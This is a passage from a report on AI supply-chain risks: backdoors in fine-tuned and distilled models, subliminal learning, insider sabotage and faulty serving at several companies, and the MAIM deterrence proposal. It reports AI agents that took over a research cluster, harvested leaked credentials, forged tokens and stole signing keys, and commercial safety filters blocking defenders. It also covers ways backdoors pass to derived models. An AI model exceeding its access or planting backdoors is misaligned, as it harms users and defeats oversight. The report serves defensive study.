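where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that training fills in, *r* is their width (the rank) and *α* sets the strength of the addition. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the developer trains only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536.

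The tampered weights therefore remain in the derived model. The addition may hide the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to train against it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, may not remove it either. In the poisoning experiments, clean training weakened some backdoors, but the ones Hu and colleagues planted in agents survived it.

Further training also makes the tampered model harder to recognise, because the finished file has a new checksum and a search for the known bad file will miss it. Rounding the weights to fit the model on a smaller computer has the same effect. Recovery is easier if the developer kept a LoRA addition as a separate file, because they can attach it to a clean copy of the original model and test the result. If they merged the addition into the tampered model and deleted the separate file, they have to repeat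 the training.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's files, so one might expect a backdoor to disappear if the outputs contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

In July 2025, however, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, a researcher instructs a teacher model to love owls and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers. A student model trained on the lists then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

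van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. They trained each student on 10,000 answers and compared it with a student whose teacher had no special preference. In one model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06 to 78 per cent.

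A simple statistical classifier could barely tell the lists apart. Given one from a panda-loving teacher and one from a neutral teacher, it would identify which was which about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A tester with thousands of lists might detect this small difference, but would need a clean copy of the teacher for comparison.

The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in a model from the French company Mistral. With some animals, students even became less likely to pick the animal their teacher favoured.

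Animal preferences are harmless, so in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to those an attacker would want. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a female name. The student was trained only on number sequences but still partly acquired the backdoor. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by hacking the game, and its student began to do the same.

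| Study | Trait in the student | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Names Trump as favourite politician | 78% | 0.06% with a neutral teacher |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answers in French after a female name | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Tries to hack the chess game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The student with the French backdoor was trained on both the written numbers and the probabilities that the teacher gave to the 32 most likely tokens at each step. Anyone who has downloaded a model can read these probabilities, but commercial services usually show customers much less. A separate version of the test used only the written numbers, with 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

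### When the effect disappears

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model weights. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original study the owl preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two student models trained on the same one million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The student based on Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The student based on Meta's Llama did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting once, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

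*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation in which a preference corresponds to a direction in the values a model computes between its input and its output. Pushing a model in the direction for cats makes it favour them and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. In a different model, the direction that produces the same numbers may have nothing to do with cats. The explanation fits the researchers' tests on ten traits, in which a model's directions most reliably predicted text from that same model.

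Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in 0.9 per cent when they gave the model a different name.

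This doesn't contradict the replications, which also used LoRA, but it makes subliminal learning seem a less dangerous way for a tampered model to spread. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, which can't have the same weights, and those with enough computing power may train all the weights instead of using LoRA. The risk is greater if a company uses one fine-tuned version of an open model to write training data for another.

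*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose, which carries more information than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher's paraphrases of other texts, after aggressive filtering for any sign of the teacher's animal preference. Of the five preferences tested, two passed on strongly, two passed on weakly, and one showed no significant effect.

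A developer who distils from a tampered teacher therefore can't rely on reading or filtering the teacher's outputs. Testing the student is more useful, but only for behaviour the developer thinks to look for. Recalling affected models is also harder than after fine-tuning, because the student contains no copy of the teacher's weights to search for. Only the developer's records can show which model wrote the training data.

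### Deployment and use by others

A company that adopts the tampered model would copy it to inference servers, perhaps in several data centres. Checking each server's copy against the company's master copy would not detect the tampering, because the master copy has the same altered weights.

Testing before release is also likely to miss the backdoor. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. If the company tests the model with 10,000 typical requests, the probability of meeting the trigger at least once is

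1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or less than one in ten. Even then, a tester would have to notice that the answer was wrong. Once the model handles a million requests a day, it will meet the trigger about ten times daily.

Finding every copy inside one company can be difficult too. After the intrusion, OpenAI set out to shut down the whole family of research models that had driven it. By 23 July staff had reported all of them stopped, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still in use. OpenAI was searching its own systems for its own model, whereas a company recalling a downloaded model might also have to search employees' laptops, backups and products that customers already have.

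In the last step, the tampering reaches a dependent service. An insurer may rent its chatbot from a software supplier, which fine-tuned a model that someone else had derived from the tampered one. The insurer sees only the chatbot's answers and may never hear of a warning that names a model three steps back. It can ask the supplier for the model's full ancestry, limit what the chatbot can do, and keep records of its answers to help identify affected customers later. Those records cannot undo the wrongful refusal of a claim. Similarly, any insecure software written by a tampered coding assistant stays in use after the assistant is removed.

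Switching the chatbot off turns a loss of integrity into a loss of availability, so the insurer may want a second model in reserve. That model should come from a different base model, because two suppliers' products can contain the same tampered weights and would then fail from the same cause.

During the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

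### Who published this model?

A hub usually identifies a model by its account name and model name. These names show where the files are, but not who last changed them. Anyone with a valid access token, a long password used by programs, can act as the account's owner within the token's permissions.

On 10 July, during the attack, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the accounts, and shared them with the other agents. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the hub. An attacker could have used such credentials to replace model files in the owners' accounts with tampered ones, and other users would have had little reason to doubt the new version.

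Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew to be affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Replacing a token protects its owner, unless the owner publishes the new one too. Tokens that expire quickly or work for only one repository would do less harm if they leaked.

An attacker can also deceive people without stolen credentials. In spring 2026 someone published a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face. Its loading script installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. Abandoned account names pose a similar risk. If a hub lets a newcomer register a deleted account's name, programs that still download from the old address may fetch the newcomer's files. The hub can prevent this by never reissuing a used name.

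### Signatures, fixed versions and safe file formats

A developer can avoid relying on names by requesting a fixed version, identified by a hash, which is a code calculated from the content, like a checksum. If someone later replaces the model, the request still returns the old version or fails. This would probably have prevented the substitution inside OpenAI, where the agent's software had a trusted name but different content. But users also miss genuine corrections until they choose a newer version.

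A digital signature ties the content to a publisher. The publisher calculates a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the publisher's public key, which they should get from somewhere the intruder does not control. If an intruder changes even one weight, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

Safe file formats address a different danger, which is that some older formats for storing models can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Newer formats hold only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. They don't protect a user who also runs a separate loading script, which is how the fake privacy tool did its damage.

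| Measure | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Replacement after the user chose the version | Tampering before that choice |
| Signature | Changes by someone without the private key | Tampering before signing, or by someone with the key |
| Weights-only file format | Hidden programs that run on opening | A backdoor in the weights |

Attackers can steal signing keys, as they did in the July attack. Agents used signing material from Hugging Face to forge an access token, which they used to download a private file. They also obtained a signing key from OpenAI's package service and made themselves administrators. Neither key was for signing models, but an attacker with a stolen model-signing key could sign a tampered file, and users would see a valid signature. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the private key off the computers that train and store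 the models.

Like a checksum, the three measures can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when its developer signed it, whether the backdoor came from poisoned training data or a tampered parent model. A signed list of a model's parents and training datasets, with the hash of each, would help other people find out whether they are affected. After a warning about one model, a hub could search these lists for that model's descendants, including student models trained on its outputs. The search would miss any descendant whose developer left the parent off the list, and it would still be up to the owners of the remaining copies to stop using them.

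## Training runs and outputs altered from inside

Someone who works for a developer can alter a model during training, before anyone signs it. They can also change the software around the finished weights, so that the same model gives users different answers.

ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging a training run, and xAI blamed an employee for an unauthorised change to its chatbot. The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were accidental, but they give an idea of how long a deliberate change might go unnoticed.

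### Weights, instructions and serving machinery

A model's answer depends on its weights, its system prompt and the machinery that serves it. A company can change the last two without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that software places before each user's request. The serving machinery includes the servers, the software that assigns each request to a server, and the programs that turn the model's numerical output into words.

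| What changes | Who can change it | Whom it reaches | How quickly the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff with access to training code, training data or saved models | Everyone who uses the model or one derived from it | Quickly if a clean earlier version exists; otherwise only by further training |
| Instructions | Staff who can edit one product's system prompt | Users of that product | Within minutes of finding the change |
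| Serving machinery | Engineers who run the servers, and suppliers of their software | Users whose requests pass through the altered part | Hours to weeks, because the cause is hard to find |

Instructions are the easiest to change, because they are written in ordinary language. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. A checksum of the weights would not reveal a change to the instructions or the machinery, since the weights stay the same.

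### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with model training. The company said, in a statement translated by Futurism, that he had disrupted a research project of its commercial technology team but had not affected commercial products or its large models. An internal memo in November said that he had tampered with the training in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, according to Wang and Jin (2024), in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

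Much larger claims had already spread online. The South China Morning Post describes posts alleging that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) stated $10 million in damages as fact. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" but did not disclose the real cost.

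If each GPU costs $2 an hour, 8,000 of them cost $384,000 a day, and the rumoured loss of $10 million would mean that the whole cluster produced nothing useful for roughly 26 days. That could have happened within two months, but only if ByteDance let a very expensive run fail for weeks. In court the company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), about the cost of running such a cluster for three days, plus expenses and a public apology. The amount is weak evidence of the true loss, because a company may not expect a doctoral student to pay more.

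The account of his actions and motive comes from ByteDance. He did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Insurance Journal, and no ruling in the case appears to be public.

An industry insider quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, blamed the sabotage on a lack of "permission isolation", which means giving each person access only to the systems their work requires. The insider added that real-time monitoring can detect abuse but is expensive and needs several departments to cooperate. Companies may have to apply the same access limits to AI agents like the ones that took over an OpenAI research cluster.

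Sabotage of a training run can also look like an ordinary fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes frequent failures in runs on tens of thousands of GPUs, including jobs that hang and calculations that return no valid number. Engineers can test for a hardware fault by rerunning the failed step from the same checkpoint on different machines. If it fails again, the cause is more likely in the code or data, and a record of who changed them will narrow the search.

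The intern allegedly disrupted training, which wastes time and money but leaves signs that something is wrong. An insider with similar access could instead add poisoned data after the training data has been filtered. No public evidence suggests that the intern tried this.

### An accidental habit in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's training of ChatGPT shows how an unwanted trait can enter a model's weights and spread. The company trained a "Nerdy" personality by rewarding answers in that style, but unintentionally gave higher rewards to metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's release, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

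The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as frequent in its responses as in the others. Further training then spread the habit beyond that personality. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026 and removed the reward, but early testers of GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, still noticed that the model mentioned goblins often.

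OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that employees noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins by reading its answers, and that no sudden fall in a test score pointed to a particular change. A slight tendency to recommend one supplier or write less secure code would be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

### Grok's altered instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted and that courts and human rights groups dispute. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such an answer when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true.

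Users noticed within hours, and xAI reversed the change the same day. It explained itself only late on the following day, according to Newsday (2025). xAI said the change had violated its policies and bypassed its review process, but it did not name the employee or give a motive. It promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts.
- Additional checks would stop employees from changing a prompt without review.
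- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Golbeck suspected that a mistake in the instruction made the answer appear far more often than intended. If so, xAI caught the change quickly because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have produced fewer strange answers. In February 2025, xAI had already blamed an employee for an instruction that suppressed criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

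A worse episode followed on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. the previous evening had added instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They included directions to match the tone of a post and reply "just like a human", according to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement. xAI said these lines made Grok echo extremist views in the conversations it joined.

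Staff noticed the answers on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. They removed and restored individual instructions to find which ones had caused the answers, then tested the repaired bot on simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong. xAI also added monitoring and new checks before release.

Publishing the system prompt could not have prevented this failure, because the update added the old instructions separately. A more reliable check would record the complete text that reaches the model and raise an alarm if it differs from the version reviewers approved.

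Another possible explanation is a deliberate instruction from xAI. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The old instructions encouraged similar answers, so both changes may have contributed. xAI's account fits the timing, since the worst answers came within a day of the update. But outsiders cannot check it, and an error in old code is less embarrassing for xAI than a deliberate instruction.

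Authorised instructions can change a model's answers, and a user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a change was authorised. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the 16 May prompt, but did not decline when it was given the July prompt.

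### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the causes.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Effect | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, reaching the last platform by 18 September | Poorer answers | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
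| Wrong setting on servers with Google's chips | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | Some requests to three models |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Likeliest token sometimes missing | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server.

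A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends a lot of them. If every request independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 would have a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.008)^45 ≈ 0.30

of being affected at least once. In reality the chance varied, and the errors were not independent. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

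The third fault affected the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one of the likely ones at random. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A flaw in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for Google's chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. If a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent and "Paris" is dropped, the software has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 3 per cent.

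Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper flaw. The flaw appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. The first fault had lasted about three weeks when Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and 30 days when the company deployed a fix.

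Anthropic normally compares a model's scores on standard tests before and after a change. A small fault can disappear in the random variation of such scores. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly and the test has *n* questions, the typical variation is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose the right server answers 90 per cent of test questions correctly and the wrong one answers 70 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls by 0.8 per cent of that 20-point gap, or 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score typically varies by 0.95 points by chance, about six times as much. The test would need about 140,000 questions for the fall to be twice the chance variation. In the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong server, the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, which a test of 1,000 questions would probably have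 detected.

Adding questions to a test does not help if the test requests take a different route from customers' requests. Anthropic therefore said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Claude often corrected an isolated mistake before the end of a test, which also concealed the faults. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look unrelated.

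Anthropic says it has since developed tests that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and that it now checks for unexpected characters before releasing a change. A company can also send the same request to two servers and compare the probabilities they give to each token. Small differences are normal because different chips round numbers differently, but a large difference can reveal a fault without running thousands of test questions. The comparison can still miss a fault that comes and goes.

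Some users suspected that Anthropic was giving them worse answers to save computing power, which the company denied. A saboteur who degraded a small share of answers could benefit if users blamed the company in the same way. The sabotage would barely change the average score. It would do little harm if it affected users at random, but more if it targeted one customer.

### The same problem in spring 2026

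Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because some users had to wait too long. In Anthropic's tests, the change had made results only slightly worse on most tasks. But users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

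On 26 March a second change introduced a fault in Claude Code. The software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after a period of inactivity, but it then kept clearing it at every turn, so the model lost track of its own work. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

The third change, made on 16 April, was a short addition to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its messages brief. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but when Anthropic later tested the effect of individual instructions more broadly, it found a 3 per cent drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

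Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's own use of the tool. As in 2025, each change affected different users at different times. The improvements the company had promised after the earlier faults evidently did not cover everything that could make answers worse. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, which suggests that the problems came from the software around the model.

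### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Grok 4, a newer model, automatically picked up one of Grok's earlier wrong outputs through web search. During the July episode Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a joke online. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the joke. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that this produced "undesirable results". xAI had already removed the faulty instructions, but it could not remove what people had posted about them, so it had to change the system prompt again.

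The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the service that uses it can do. When Tesla added Grok to its cars in July 2025, it said the assistant "does not issue commands to your car", according to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. So a driver might hear an offensive or false answer, but it could not steer the car.

A coding agent can act on its own output. Suppose an online shop lets an agent edit its software, and a fault in the system running the agent's model inserts a wrong token into a line that sets a discount. If the token causes a syntax error, the program will not run, and the agent sees the error message and corrects the line, which takes a minute or two.

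If the token is a valid but wrong number, the program still runs. The shop's automatic tests check that customers can pay, but not that the discount is right, so the next system installs the new version and the shop starts charging the wrong prices. Asking the model to review the edit might not help either, because with a fault like the misdirected requests of August 2025, the review would probably go to the same bad server.

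Suppose one edit in 1,000 contains an error of this kind and tests catch 95 per cent of them. A company whose agents make 2,000 edits a day would install one bad edit every ten days on average. During an eight-day fault, 1,000 such companies would install about 800 bad edits in total.

Those edits would stay in the companies' software after the AI provider had repaired its servers. The provider can help by publishing the exact dates of the fault and the models it affected, as Anthropic did. A company that has recorded which model made each edit, and when, can then recheck the edits from that period. It can also require a person's approval, or an independent test of the amounts, before any change to prices or payments goes live.

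## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI data centres

A government might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI data centres to stop the rival from using AI to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that such threats could help keep the peace between great powers, and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

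The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

### The argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Their argument has five premises:

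1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rival states understand this and would not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. Rivals can see such a project taking shape and can sabotage it, because it needs huge data centres and most developers have poor security.
4. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, even at some risk of war.
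5. The state behind the project expects this, and would rather hold back than lose the project or fight.

The conclusion is that no state tries to dominate the others through AI, as long as everyone's projects remain open to sabotage.

The first premise rests largely on the idea of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a small lead could then quickly become an overwhelming one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are less sure. They point out that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model, and could perhaps protect enough nuclear weapons to deter even an opponent with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months today is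 weak evidence of how large the gap would be once a recursion begins.

The argument is both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one without the other. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the prediction, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives

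0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but that chance is 42 per cent on his first two figures alone. The 25 per cent is the chance that there is such a delay and the United States also gives in. The estimate leaves out the case in which the threat works without China having to attack. All three inputs are personal judgements.

### From spying to open attack

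Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible responses by severity. A state can start with a mild one and give its rival a chance to stop.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Spying | Collect information about a rival's projects and scientists |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, degrade training runs or make GPUs fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupt a project without hiding the attack |
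| Physical attack | Strike data centres |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI |

Under the proposal, states would become better at cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles. But Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many researchers consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible. An attack on cooling, for example, would probably cause only a temporary outage if staff regained control quickly. Cyberattacks may therefore be too weak to stop a determined state.

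The last step also changes the threat from denial to punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difference. Denial makes a project likely to fail, while punishment makes its owner worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is therefore denial, while threatening a rival's other assets is punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided the threat is credible.

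Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the arrangement to need maintenance, so they propose that states discuss which projects they would attack, learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and build large data centres away from cities. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

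### Can rivals see what is being built?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can follow each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less equipment than its American competitors. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying on a project also makes it easier to copy, so its owner has a strong reason to hide it or spread false information.

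A government could therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance every year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64.

A mistake need not lead to an attack, but an arrangement that has to last for years must be able to survive one.

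Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept data centre inspections and checks on where chips are located. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a line if it can detect the crossing only after the rival has agreed to inspections. The government would first have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects, and states tend to resist blackmail.

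Arnold and Abecassis have the stronger argument for now. Satellite photographs show the size of a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspections might reveal that, but the tools for inspecting without exposing trade secrets are still largely unproven.

### Which step would trigger an attack?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model built to write software will usually also be better at AI research, so a developer can approach the point that would provoke an attack without intending to. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training when they give it better tools.

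The defenders of MAIM propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, when thousands of AI systems would be doing fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections place superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks the gap could be much shorter and that waiting for this point leaves almost no margin for error.

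Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but he thinks Russia is still more cautious than it would be if it were sure of going unpunished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues instead that deterrence requires clear lines that states can monitor.

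Ambiguity seems to work best when the forbidden act is rare and obviously hostile, such as taking down a power grid. AI companies, however, routinely automate more of their research. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### Moving the computers out of reach

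A state could try to escape the threat by spreading its training over many sites, hiding or burying its data centres, or rebuilding them after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider all of these possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would also take a lot of time and effort, making it harder for the state to stay competitive. Another defender of MAIM, responding to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that a rival could threaten to attack a large underground site before it was finished.

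Computing is concentrated at present because the processors in a training run usually need to sit close together, and this supports the proposal's defenders. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, predicts that this advantage will fade as algorithms and hardware improve. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and using them could lead to nuclear war.

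MAIM therefore depends on imperfect security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security must be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage one another's projects. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

The proposal has a serious weakness because a developer can't leave a security flaw open only to foreign governments. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved neither a government nor a criminal group. Better protection against thieves and runaway AI agents would also make the milder forms of sabotage harder.

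### Early attack and escalation

If each side expects the other to attack once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold fears that this could escalate until suspicion alone is enough to start a conflict. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also warn that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early.

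Wildeford and Delaney raise the opposite possibility, that states would be too frightened to attack. In 2018 an American review of nuclear policy said the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might then treat their threats as a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They blame the danger of early attacks on the race itself, and expect warnings, talks and gradual escalation to reduce that danger. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they made this comparison, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and a regional war followed. These events do not show that the earlier sabotage caused the war,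 but they make Iran a weak example of how to keep such a conflict limited.

The proposal's supporters are right that an uncontrolled race could also end in war. But a public threat adds its own danger, because a government that has made one may feel it must attack to protect its credibility, even if the evidence against its rival is doubtful.

Other researchers at RAND propose relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, which would presumably leave an attacker with less to gain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

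### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause only a delay. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the strategy exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but neither side's AI development stopped. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

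Physical destruction may also buy less time than one would expect if the rival is expanding quickly. If a state's computing capacity doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a share *f* of it, the state returns to its previous capacity after

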